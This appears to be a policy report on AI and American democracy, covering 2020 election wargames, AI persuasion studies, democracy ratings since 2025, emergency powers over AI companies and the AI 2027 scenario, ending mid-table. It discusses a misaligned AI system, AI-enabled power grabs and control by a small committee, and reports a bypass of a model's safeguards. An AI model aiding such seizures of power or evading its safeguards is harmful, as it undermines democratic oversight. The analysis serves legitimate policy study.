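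In all four exercises, the Trump team immediately cast doubt on the count, even in the one where Trump later accepted defeat. It persuaded Republican legislatures to send Congress rival lists of electors, and in one exercise it had the attorney general seize mail ballots. Republican officials mostly went along, but once, four Republican senators broke with their party and gave Biden the presidency. The Biden team was usually more cautious, but when Biden won the popular vote and lost the Electoral College, it tried to overturn certified results in states with Democratic governors.

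Much of this resembles what followed. Trump contested the result until January 6, 2021, when his supporters attacked the Capitol while Congress was counting the votes. But no state legislature sent Congress its own electors, a move that the Transition Integrity Project had doubted was realistic. Few of the project's players came from state governments, and it did not model the lawsuits in detail. The players also spent so long fighting over the result that they learned little about the handover.

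Conservatives held exercises too. The Claremont Institute's *79 Days Report* describes a simulation, also from 2020, in which court fights over several states last until January 6. It reached one of the same conclusions, that the country would probably not know the winner on election night. In June 2024, a separate group described on the Heritage Foundation's website held exercises under the name Transition Integrity Project.

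The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, ran the Democracy Futures Project in 2024. Its exercises started later, with an authoritarian president already in office. The organizers concluded that a president willing to abuse federal power would be hard to stop, although states and other opponents could slow him down. The 2020 players had similarly found that an incumbent who ignored norms had a huge advantage.

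Congress has since closed some of the gaps that the players exploited. Under the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022, Congress must normally accept the electors certified by a state's governor, unless a court rules otherwise. An objection now needs the support of a fifth of each house. Anyone trying to change a result in 2028 would therefore have to focus on state officials and judges before the electors vote.

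### Which moves AI would change

| Move in the 2020 exercises | What limits it today | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations and lawsuits over alleged irregularities | The supply of lawyers and investigators | A campaign could challenge the count in thousands of counties at once |
| Pressure on election officials | Supporters' time | Each official could receive endless personal messages from invented voters |
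| Seizing mail ballots | Agents and postal workers can refuse | Little, while people do this work |
| Sending troops into cities | Soldiers and commanders can refuse | A great deal, if autonomous units obey the president directly |
| Work stoppages in support of a full count | How many workers join | Strikes lose their force where AI does the work |

Campaigns could use existing AI for lawsuits and messages. Replacing soldiers or striking workers would take far more capable systems and years of purchasing, so it belongs in scenarios about later elections unless progress is very fast. Speed could matter as early as 2028, since the players found that each campaign's opening move was often decisive. But election officials can also use AI to check counts and answer false claims within hours, so the effect depends on whether officials and campaigns have equally good systems.

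### What the evidence on persuasion supports

AI could also influence the vote itself. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is a stronger result than in the earlier experiments that Davidson cited, where AI was nearly as persuasive as the best people.

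A donation is a better test than a survey answer because it costs money, but it doesn't show how someone will vote. Most people in a presidential election already know the candidates and have long-standing party loyalties. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and estimated that its average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero, so even tripling the effect would not change much.

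A small effect can decide a close election, however, such as that of 2016. In 2020 Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by about 43,000 votes in total, so about 21,500 switched votes would have produced a tie in the Electoral College. If one conversation in 200 with an AI changed a vote, which is a generous assumption given the field experiments, a campaign would need 4.3 million conversations in states where 11.7 million people voted. AI could hold that many at once, but more than a third of the voters would have to agree to talk to a campaign's chatbot. If both campaigns did the same, most of the effect would cancel out.

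People already use AI assistants every day, so a hidden slant in one, like the instructions in *AI 2027*, is more worrying than a campaign chatbot that has to find an audience. Persuading a few officials may also be easier than persuading millions of voters. The AI Futures Project writes that its race ending would work even if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The experiments on donors and debaters don't test this assumption about officials.

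### Branches for a scenario

A scenario that runs past November 2028 needs to answer three questions about the election, each by a known date.

| Question | Deadline | Lower-risk branch | Higher-risk branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access to the strongest AI? | Start of the primaries, early 2028 | All serious candidates, on published terms | The president's side, or whomever a committee chooses |
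| Who certifies the result? | December 13, 2028 | State officials who check paper ballots, with courts settling disputes | Officials who rely on an AI tool that one side controls |
| Who commands the government's AI projects during a dispute? | Noon on January 20, 2029 | Officials under rules fixed before the vote, with no major changes until the handover | The outgoing president alone |

The law partly settles who is in command. The president's term ends at noon on January 20 even if nobody has won. If neither a president nor a vice president has qualified by then, the speaker of the House is next in line to act as president. But the players in 2020 worried that rivals abroad might exploit doubt about who was commander in chief. The same doubt would arise for an AI system instructed to obey the president if two people claimed the office, and whoever maintained the system could decide which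 of them it obeyed.

In *AI 2027*, a handover to the other party would replace the officials on the committee but not the executives. The unelected executives would then have the most influence over whose orders the AI followed. Writers could test this by changing one event in the story, so that the vice president loses a decisive state by a few thousand votes and refuses to concede.

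## Measured democratic decline in the United States since 2025

Most writers whose scenarios reach the 2028 election assume that American democracy is in the same condition as before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Four organizations that rate the country have lowered their scores since then, but they disagree about how far it has fallen. Both sides of that disagreement can cite evidence from the midterm elections of November 3, 2026.

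### Four ratings

V-Dem published its scores for 2025 in March 2026. Freedom House, an American organization that scores political rights and civil liberties, published its own that month in *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026). The latest American figure from the yearly Democracy Index of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a sister company of The Economist, appears in *U.S. democracy ratings hit new lows as public dissatisfaction grows* (2026). Bright Line Watch, a project run by American political scientists, asks hundreds of their colleagues to rate the country several times a year. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports the July survey, which had 568 respondents.

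| Rating | Scale | Before | After | Fall as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index | 0 to 1 | 0.75 (2024) | 0.57 (2025) | 18% |
| V-Dem, Electoral Democracy Index | 0 to 1 | 0.84 (2024) | 0.74 (2025) | 10% |
| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 84 (2024) | 81 (2025) | 3% |
| EIU | 0 to 10 | 7.85 (2024) | 7.65 (2025) | 2% |
| Bright Line Watch | 0 to 100 | 67 (November 2024) | 53 (April 2025), then 60 (July 2026) | 14%, then 7% |

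V-Dem recorded by far the largest fall. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores in its data, which go back to 1789, show a larger one-year drop. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded. The uncertainty range for the 2025 American score is 0.51 to 0.62.

Under the index's formula, the liberal component and the electoral score each account for roughly half of the decline. If only the liberal component had fallen, the index would have dropped to about 0.66, and if only the electoral score had fallen, to about 0.65. The published totals imply that the liberal component went from about 0.89 to about 0.74. That is below the 0.8 cut-off for a liberal democracy, so the United States lost a status it had held for more than 50 years. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) explains that V-Dem now classes it as an electoral democracy.

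*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the electoral side of American democracy as stable "for now". But the electoral index also covers freedom of expression and the media, and experts lowered the country's scores in those areas. Experts score fraud and the running of elections only in election years, so the 2025 figures for these still describe the November 2024 election. The scores due in spring 2027 will be the first to cover a national election held during Trump's second term.

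Weaker oversight by Congress explains much of the decline in the liberal component of V-Dem's democracy index. V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints fell by a third in one year to its lowest point in over a century, mainly because experts judged that Congress had largely stopped investigating the executive. This measure is the most likely to recover, since Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised investigations. A recovery would first appear in the scores published in spring 2028, but it would not show whether the executive was handing over what Congress asked for.

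Freedom House still rates the United States "Free", and Dawn's *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index* (2026) puts it level with South Africa. The score is the lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002, but most of the decline came before 2025. The score was above 90 a decade earlier and had fallen by at least six points before that year. Freedom House's method also dampens sudden change because it adds up 25 questions worth up to four points each, so a three-point fall can mean a one-point drop on three questions. V-Dem's formula multiplies some of its terms, which amplifies sudden change. The EIU had already called the United States a "flawed democracy" for years, and its new score is also a record low.

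Bright Line Watch is the only one of the four to show a rebound. Its July rating of 60 was the highest of Trump's second term and about equal to the low point of his first. Its experts rated the United States level with Mexico and far below Britain, which scored 83. Lawyers are more pessimistic. According to UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026), federal judges, leading lawyers and law professors reported politicized law enforcement and executive overreach.

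### The midterms as a test

Before the midterms, election experts surveyed by the news site Votebeat thought federal agents might disrupt voting but doubted that anyone would overturn a result (Rakich, 2026, *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere*). The administration had tried and failed to change election rules by executive order and lawsuit (Swenson and Sanders, 2026, *Democrats’ faith in election results is falling but still exceeds Republicans’*). In October it sued California over ballots mailed to people it said were noncitizens and warned that election workers who processed such ballots could face prosecution. In a poll, seven in ten Americans doubted that Trump would accept a Republican defeat (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Seven in 10 Americans Doubt Trump Will Accept Midterm Results*).

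Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and gained dozens of House seats in the 2026 midterms, according to CBS News' *These House and Senate midterm races don't have winners yet* (2026). Trump said on election night that he would accept the results, but a few days later he asked online whether anybody really believed the election had been honest. Most Republicans did not join him in questioning the result. An Associated Press fact-check, carried in Boston 25 News' *Alaskans wait for more votes in US Senate and governor’s races*, found few false claims of rigging and many concessions.

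Certification also went smoothly in two states where it had caused trouble before. In Arizona, no county tried to avoid certifying, unlike in 2020 and 2022, according to KJZZ's *Arizona’s leaders certify midterm results. Counties don't claim fraud* (2026). CBS News reported that Michigan's board of two Democrats and two Republicans voted unanimously to certify, although a former Republican state senator had asked it to audit voting machines first. When a board member asked him if he had evidence of altered votes, he said he could not have any without inspecting the machines.

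The midterms were an easier test than the 2020 election because there was so little to dispute. *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026) quotes Brendan Nyhan, a co-director of Bright Line Watch, who thinks the clear result was hard to deny. Steven Levitsky, a political scientist at Harvard, gives more credit to courts and to the lawyers who challenged the administration's moves. Both explanations probably hold. Courts and lawyers will still be there in 2028, but the result may be less clear, because a presidential race can come down to a few thousand votes in one state.

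Republicans were less likely than the public as a whole to trust the 2026 midterms. According to TPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026), 66 percent of Americans thought the elections were fair, but fewer than half of Republican voters did. Republican trust in the count was 52 percent, down from more than 80 percent after Trump's win in 2024 but well above the 22 percent of 2020. A losing candidate in 2028 would find an audience for claims of fraud, but would have fewer officials to help, since most election deniers who ran for posts overseeing statewide elections lost.

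### Do the ratings exaggerate?

All four ratings rest on people's judgment, and the raters may share a bias. Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, compared expert ratings around the world with countable indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and by how much. These indicators showed little decline over the previous decade. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because the press now covers backsliding heavily.

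V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen replied in the same journal that counts can also be biased, because someone has to choose what to count. They also found little sign that their experts had become harsher raters over time. Michael Miller, a political scientist, argued that relying on countable indicators works worst in democracies, where leaders can do a lot of damage before they stop losing elections.

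Little and Meng wrote before Trump's second term, but their approach is easy to apply to it. In 2026 the president's party lost both chambers, most losers conceded and officials certified the results, so by those measures it looks like a normal midterm. A ruling party's defeat shows that elections still decide who governs, but it is weak evidence of how the party governed before it lost. Hungary's voters removed their ruling party in 2026, after V-Dem had classed the country as an electoral autocracy for years.

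Bright Line Watch keeps a list of specific events, with written rules for deciding whether each has happened. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events it was tracking for 2025–2026 had occurred. For example, a federal court had held part of the executive branch in contempt, and senior Justice Department officials had overridden normal procedures to pursue the president's opponents. Because the list records events rather than impressions, its results are harder to dismiss as pessimism. But Bright Line Watch chose the events itself and started the list only in December 2025, so nobody can say how many such events a typical presidency would produce.

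The evidence on whether the American experts are biased is mixed. Bright Line Watch found that their past forecasts had been too pessimistic, and it now corrects for this. In September 2025 they expected their ratings to fall further by 2027, according to Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025), and the ratings rose instead. However, they raised their scores under the same president, which a simple partisan bias would not predict. They were also more confident than the public that officials would count the votes correctly.

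V-Dem's steering committee is more cautious than V-Dem's report. In the report, Nord and colleagues write that the "dismantling" of American democracy has a speed "unprecedented in modern history", though the opening page has a disclaimer that the report does not speak for the project as a whole. In its statement on the data, the steering committee calls the drops "considerable" and by far the largest in American history, and stresses the uncertainty around them. Scenario writers can use V-Dem's scores without adopting the report's language.

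### Two arguments about what the change means

The Trump administration denies that American democracy has declined. A White House spokeswoman told Langfitt that the president had done more than any other to ensure free and fair elections. On executive power, the administration argues that regulators and career officials had escaped the voters' control, and that putting them under an elected president makes government more democratic. The Supreme Court gave this view a major victory in 2026 with *Trump v. Slaughter*, which ended legal protections against firing the leaders of independent agencies. Nine in ten of Bright Line Watch's experts called the ruling a threat to democracy.

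The administration has a reasonable objection to part of the measured decline. V-Dem counts oversight of the executive by other bodies as part of liberal democracy, so it records a decline whenever an elected president takes control of a watchdog, even with the courts' approval. Someone who thinks the Constitution gives the president this control can reasonably disagree with that measure. The objection does not apply to the rest of the decline, because a president can control the bureaucracy without censoring the media, restricting academic expression or prosecuting opponents. The Supreme Court also limited presidential control when it ruled against the attempt to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board.

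Levitsky and the political scientist Lucan Way argue the opposite. In *The Path to American Authoritarianism*, a 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, they predicted a slide into competitive authoritarianism, a system in which the opposition competes in real elections but the government tilts them by abusing the state's powers. By the end of that year they thought the United States had become such a system. In July 2026, 41 percent of experts surveyed chose a description of tilted elections and weak checks, while 55 percent chose free and fair elections with moderate checks. V-Dem's figures support the majority's view, because even the low estimate of the electoral score, 0.69, is far above the 0.5 that separates democracies from autocracies.

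The midterms do not settle the matter either, since oppositions sometimes win under competitive authoritarianism. Levitsky told Langfitt that the administration had tried to centralize voter lists, restrict mail voting and redraw House districts across the country, and that "none of that worked." The attempts support his view of the government's intentions, but their failure counts against the claim that the system was already tilted enough to matter. He expects further attempts but thinks they will be less successful, because Trump is weaker and Democrats will control Congress.

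### Forecasts for 2028 and after

The most useful forecasts for a scenario writer are conditional on who wins the 2028 presidential election, though not on any AI development. Bright Line Watch's experts expected U.S. democracy to be rated 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins. The 23-point gap between the best and worst cases is larger than the whole fall in the rating from November 2024 to April 2025.

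On average, the experts also gave the US political system a 24 percent chance of having free elections with strong checks in 2032, a 41 percent chance of free elections with moderate checks, a 27 percent chance of tilted elections with weak checks, and an 8 percent chance of rulers whom voters cannot remove. The last two add up to 35 percent. Backsliding democracies fared much worse in the research that von Knebel cites, but many were younger and poorer than the United States. The experts' 35 percent is therefore defensible, though it depends on the United States being an exception.

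For 2027–2028, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave these probabilities in August 2026:

| Event in 2027–2028 | Metaculus forecast |
|---|---|
| A federal court holds part of the executive in contempt | 75% |
| The Justice Department announces a case against a high-profile opposition figure | 53% |
| Congress enacts new voting restrictions | 51% |
| The president or another official tells law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 45% |

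The midterms have made the forecast about voting restrictions out of date, because a Democratic Congress is very unlikely to pass them. The event in the last row comes closest to the defiance of courts that a scenario would need, and forecasters disagree about it most. Estimates of its probability from Bright Line Watch's experts, corrected for pessimism, and from three AI forecasting systems range from 11 to 24 percent. A scenario in which the executive defies the courts by 2028 is therefore unlikely but not far-fetched, and a writer can cite these numbers to support it without invoking AI as a cause.

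### Where AI scenarios start

The AI scenarios written since 2024 do not start from this record. In *AI 2027* and the scenario sets by Özcan and colleagues, Pavel and colleagues, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota, American institutions begin intact, and any decline starts with AI. These works all date from 2025, before V-Dem had any data on Trump's second term, though Bright Line Watch had already recorded its low of 53 by the end of April. Anthropic's *2028* and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* came out after V-Dem's report and could have drawn on it, but neither starts from the decline it recorded. Amodei's early 2026 remark on eroding safeguards came closest, but he did not build a scenario on it.

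The starting score affects how much of the decline a writer attributes to AI. Suppose a scenario ends in 2030 with the United States scoring 0.45 on the Liberal Democracy Index. A writer who starts from 0.75 would attribute a fall of 0.30 to AI. A writer who starts from 0.57 would attribute only 0.12 to AI, less than the 0.18 already lost through ordinary politics. The first writer would advise governments to concentrate on AI companies and military systems, while the second would advise them to start with courts and Congress.

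The slower ending of *AI 2027* depends on someone being able to object at several points. Those points would play out differently depending on whether the scenario began with the checks on power of 2024, those of mid-2026, or the opposition Congress that takes office in January 2027.

| Moment in *AI 2027* | Checks as in 2024 | Checks as in mid-2026 | Opposition Congress from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
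| A whistleblower leaks the memo, October 2027 | Congress investigates, and the leaker has some legal protection | Congress holds few hearings, and the leaker risks prosecution | Congress issues subpoenas, but the leaker still risks prosecution |
| The oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down | Officials can vote against the president at some political cost | The president replaces officials who disagree | The president can still replace them, but has to explain it to hostile committees |
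| Members consider helping only the vice president, September 2028 | The minority tells Congress and the press | The minority doubts that Congress would act | The minority has a Congress eager to listen |

The vote to slow down is the most fragile of the three. If the president wanted to race ahead, replacing two officials who had voted to slow down would turn 6–4 into 4–6 and lead to the ending where AI destroys humanity. Under the checks of 2024, a president could also have dismissed cabinet members, but he would have expected resignations, hearings and bad headlines. After two years in which such dismissals became routine, including at regulators, the backlash would be weaker. It would grow if the opposition controlled Congress, though not to its old level, because the president would keep the powers that the Supreme Court has confirmed.

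The same Congress could also make a crisis more likely. In *AI 2027*, the legislators most eager to stop AI are mainly in the opposition party. If that party controlled both chambers in October 2027, it could subpoena the company's records and refuse to fund the government's AI program, and the president would have to compromise or defy it. He would probably have complied with a court order to hand over the records under the old starting point, but under the new one, the Metaculus forecast gives a close to even chance that he or another official tells law enforcement to ignore some court order.

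## Emergency powers and government control of AI companies

A president might be able to control an AI company in a crisis without defying a court. Congress has passed several laws that let presidents give orders to private firms, and it mostly leaves presidents to judge when a crisis justifies using them. Crisis scenarios set in the United States usually rely on one of these laws.

### What the law allows

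The Defense Production Act (DPA), passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make companies fill government orders before those of other customers, and direct scarce materials, services and facilities to national defense. It also lets the government demand information. In 2023 President Biden relied on the act in an executive order requiring developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

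The original Defense Production Act (DPA) also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Under the DPA today, a president could make an AI company serve the Pentagon first or reserve its computing capacity for a defense project, but would have a much weaker case for taking its data centers. However, a section of the 1948 draft law lets the government take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory military order. That section covers "articles or materials", and it is unclear whether a model or computing time counts as either.

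The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how a president declares an emergency. The Act itself gives the president no direct power over companies, but a declaration allows the president to use more than 100 powers in other laws. An emergency lasts a year, and the president can renew it any number of times. Congress can end one early only with a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

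Of the laws that a declared national emergency unlocks, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is probably the most useful against an AI company. The president must identify an unusual threat that comes mainly from abroad, and can then block or control dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs, because a power to regulate imports is not a power to tax them. A president could still use the law to cut off a model's foreign customers or a company's foreign investors. The leading AI companies have many of both, so the government could claim that much of their business falls under IEEPA.

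Chief Justice Roberts also argued in that case that courts should demand clear authorization from Congress before accepting a sweeping claim of power, even in an emergency. Only two colleagues joined that part of his opinion. An AI company challenging an unprecedented order could cite this argument but could not count on a majority of the Court to accept it.

When no law covers an order, courts turn to *Youngstown*. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against him. Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson proposed in his concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against Congress's will. A president who seized data centers would probably do badly on this test,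 because Congress once included a seizure power in the DPA and then let it expire.

| Order to an AI company | Strongest legal basis | How a court might rule |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the Pentagon before other customers | DPA | Probably lawful, as this is the ordinary use of the act |
| Cut off foreign users or investors | IEEPA or export controls | Probably lawful if the threat is mainly foreign |
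| Remove a model's limits on military use | DPA | Uncertain, since the company does not sell such a product |
| Hand over its data centers | 1948 draft law | Doubtful, unless the company had refused a valid military order |
| Replace its chief executive | None that is clear | Probably unlawful without the company's consent |

### How *AI 2027* uses the DPA

In August 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, the White House makes a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project notes that this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the rivals' chief executives resisted.

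In October, after the leak about the misaligned system, the government takes control by amending its existing contract with OpenBrain, without using emergency powers. The amendment creates the Oversight Committee, made up of company leaders and a few officials. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

By November, OpenBrain has spent a month building a safer but weaker system, and the Chinese developer DeepCent is catching up. The president uses the DPA to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and make them sell it most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, against DeepCent's 10 percent. Executives from the five companies and more officials join the committee, bringing it to its full size of 10 to 20 members.

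A forced sale is closer to the expired requisition power than to a priority order. In the story, this problem is avoided because the other chief executives agree to the deal beforehand. They accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they and much of their staff join the merged project. In effect, they trade their companies' independence for a share of control over OpenBrain, and the DPA gives the trade a legal form. Their shareholders would have reason to sue, since they would lose valuable assets for almost nothing, but none does in the story.

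A refusal by one company would have affected the balance of power within the United States more than the race with DeepCent. The five companies supply 30 percentage points of the world's computing power, an average of six each. Without one average company's share, OpenBrain would still have had 44 percent, more than four times as much as DeepCent. The United States would also have kept a second independent developer, which Davidson thinks would provide much of the protection against a coup that wider competition offers.

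### Does the committee give up its power?

The slower ending of *AI 2027* leaves the committee in control of superintelligent AI, although the 2028 election goes ahead more or less fairly. In an appendix titled "So who rules the future?", the AI Futures Project gives reasons the committee might later give up this power and reasons it might keep it.

A small group that controlled advanced AI might surrender that control because some of its members would prefer a world in which power is widely shared. If others plotted against democracy, these members could alert the press or Congress, and undecided members might not want to defend the plot in public. Control of the AI could then pass to Congress. Because Congress is a larger group, more of its members are likely to care about outsiders, and legislators who opposed a power grab might be able to delay it until voters could weigh in. Control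 could eventually return to the public.

Some members of the committee would have no moral objection to keeping power, and they could purge, overrule or buy off the rest. Others might have broken the law on their way up and fear that a more open government would use AI to find out. The committee would also have an easier path to dictatorship than anyone before it, because its AI could propose low-risk, bloodless plans that even looked democratic. To keep the public from noticing, the committee would probably have to deny people access to honest AI permanently.

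Most of the committee's reasons for surrendering power depend on outsiders, such as a newspaper that prints the leak or a Congress that acts on it, while its reasons for keeping power do not. The state of Congress and the press in 2028 could therefore decide the outcome. Fear also pushes both sides of the committee toward seizing power, which each would see as a temporary act of defense. The AI Futures Project imagines executives who tell themselves they must act before the president makes the AIs loyal to him, and a president who decides to restore democratic authority by executive order and find a lasting solution later.

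The AI Futures Project stresses that this ending is a forecast and that it does not endorse many of the choices in it.

### Two government actions against Anthropic in 2026

The US government has used legal powers against a leading AI company twice in one year, though neither case seems to have required a new emergency declaration.

The first began as a contract dispute. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, and they later negotiated over how the military could use its Claude models. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. The newsletter ExoBrain (2026) reported that the Pentagon gave the company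 until the end of February 27, 2026 to drop its limits. If it refused, the Pentagon might declare it a supply-chain risk or compel it under the DPA. These threats were hard to reconcile, since compelling Anthropic implied that the Pentagon could not do without a model it was also threatening to treat as too risky to use.

Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The company challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found one designation illegal and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a company that had criticized it.

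On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because its own case depended on what Anthropic does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

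Both rulings stood after the September decision. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work, but the appeals court's ruling does not stop other agencies from using Claude. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

The appeals ruling makes it harder to rely on Forethought's proposal that developers train military AI to refuse illegal orders, because the majority accepted that a model's built-in refusals can count as a security risk. The case concerned tasks that the Pentagon regards as lawful, which differ from helping with an obvious coup. But in a constitutional crisis, the legality of an order would be in doubt, and the Pentagon would be the first to judge it.

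The other action was faster. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from accessing its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would have to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government's order therefore caused the full suspension, although it covered only some of the users.

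The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. The company replied that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry, according to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department later lifted the controls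 and that access began to return on July 1.

The order took effect within hours and lasted less than three weeks, but the Washington appeals court ruled in Anthropic's case seven months after the Pentagon's deadline. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives five months after the president uses the Defense Production Act. A lawsuit that took as long as Anthropic's would end after superintelligence arrived. One that took eight weeks, as the steel companies' case did from seizure to Supreme Court ruling, would end in January 2028, about three months before superintelligence.

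### Do emergencies erode democracies?

The best-known comparative evidence is in Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), which studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to decline during a state of emergency than at other times. For example, if the yearly risk were 4 percent in normal times, it would be 7 percent in an emergency, so most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

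The finding fits the theory that emergencies let leaders remove checks by legal means, but it does not prove that emergencies cause democratic decline. Governments declare emergencies during wars, revolts and economic crises, which can themselves damage a democracy. Leaders who already plan to weaken the courts also have more reason to declare an emergency.

Emergency rule ended in India but returned in Hungary. Indira Gandhi ruled India under an emergency for 21 months from June 1975. She jailed opponents and censored the press, but she also called an election, which she lost. Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date in March 2020. It withdrew the power within three months, but his government declared a new emergency in 2022 because of the war in Ukraine.

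The United States fits the comparison poorly. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one that President Carter declared in 1979 over the hostage crisis in Iran. A simple count of emergencies would put the country under emergency rule for more than four decades, though its democracy was stable for most of that time. Most of these emergencies impose sanctions on foreigners and change little at home. An emergency that gave the president control of the strongest AI systems would be closer to Hungary's, and might be worse, because AI could carry out decrees that officials would have delayed.

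### The case for acting quickly

Sometimes a government may have to act before Congress or a court can consider the matter. If the method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards had let anyone attack power grids, a same-day order would have been the right response. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain replaces a dangerous system that speeds up research 70 times with a safer one that speeds it up about 20 times, and it regains its lead over China only because the consolidation gives it more computing power. The same order that allows time for safety work also puts all the leading American systems under one committee.

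Some people want the government to centralize AI development without waiting for a crisis. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might allow the government to create such a project. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* argues for preparing policy in advance, partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers. Preparing in advance also makes sense for emergency powers, since limits are easier to agree on before anyone knows who will be president in the crisis.

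### Keeping emergency control temporary

Time limits are the most common safeguard. A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would cap at one year any use of the DPA to control the civilian distribution of a material (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The president could extend this by up to 180 days, but would have to report personally to Congress that national defense required it.

If that cap had applied to the consolidation in *AI 2027*, the order would have expired in November 2028, the month of the election, or in spring 2029 with the extension, both after superintelligence arrived. A 90-day limit would have forced a decision in February 2028, about two months before superintelligence arrived.

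An expiry date does little if the action is hard to undo. When the DPA lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, agencies could not sign new priority contracts but could arguably keep placing orders under old ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. If OpenBrain had bought its rivals' chips under a government order, it would keep them after the order expired. A president could instead order the rivals to lend computing time. They would then get their machines back on a fixed date and could compete again.

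Congress could also make emergencies expire unless it votes to extend them. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency continues unless Congress can override a veto, so a president needs the support of only a third of one chamber. A 2019 Senate bill proposed ending emergencies after 30 days without a vote to extend them, which would require a president to win a majority in Congress. South Africa's constitution goes further and requires 60 percent of the National Assembly to approve every extension after the first. Such a rule might have obstructed the president in *AI 2027*, because the opposition in Congress was already eager to stop AI.

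The DPA already gives Congress some of this leverage, since most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave September 30, 2026 as the expiry date. The House bill would postpone that date by five years, according to the service's later overview, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Congress would then give up its chance to attach conditions until 2031, by which time most of the crises in AI scenarios would be over.

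## Political control of AI oversight bodies

A president who controls the agencies that test and regulate AI companies has less need for emergency powers. These oversight bodies are independent if their staff can announce findings the government dislikes and keep their jobs. Abolishing one usually takes a law and draws attention, but a government can get much the same result by changing who works there, what they work on or who sees the results.

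### Six methods and their signs

| Method | Observable sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
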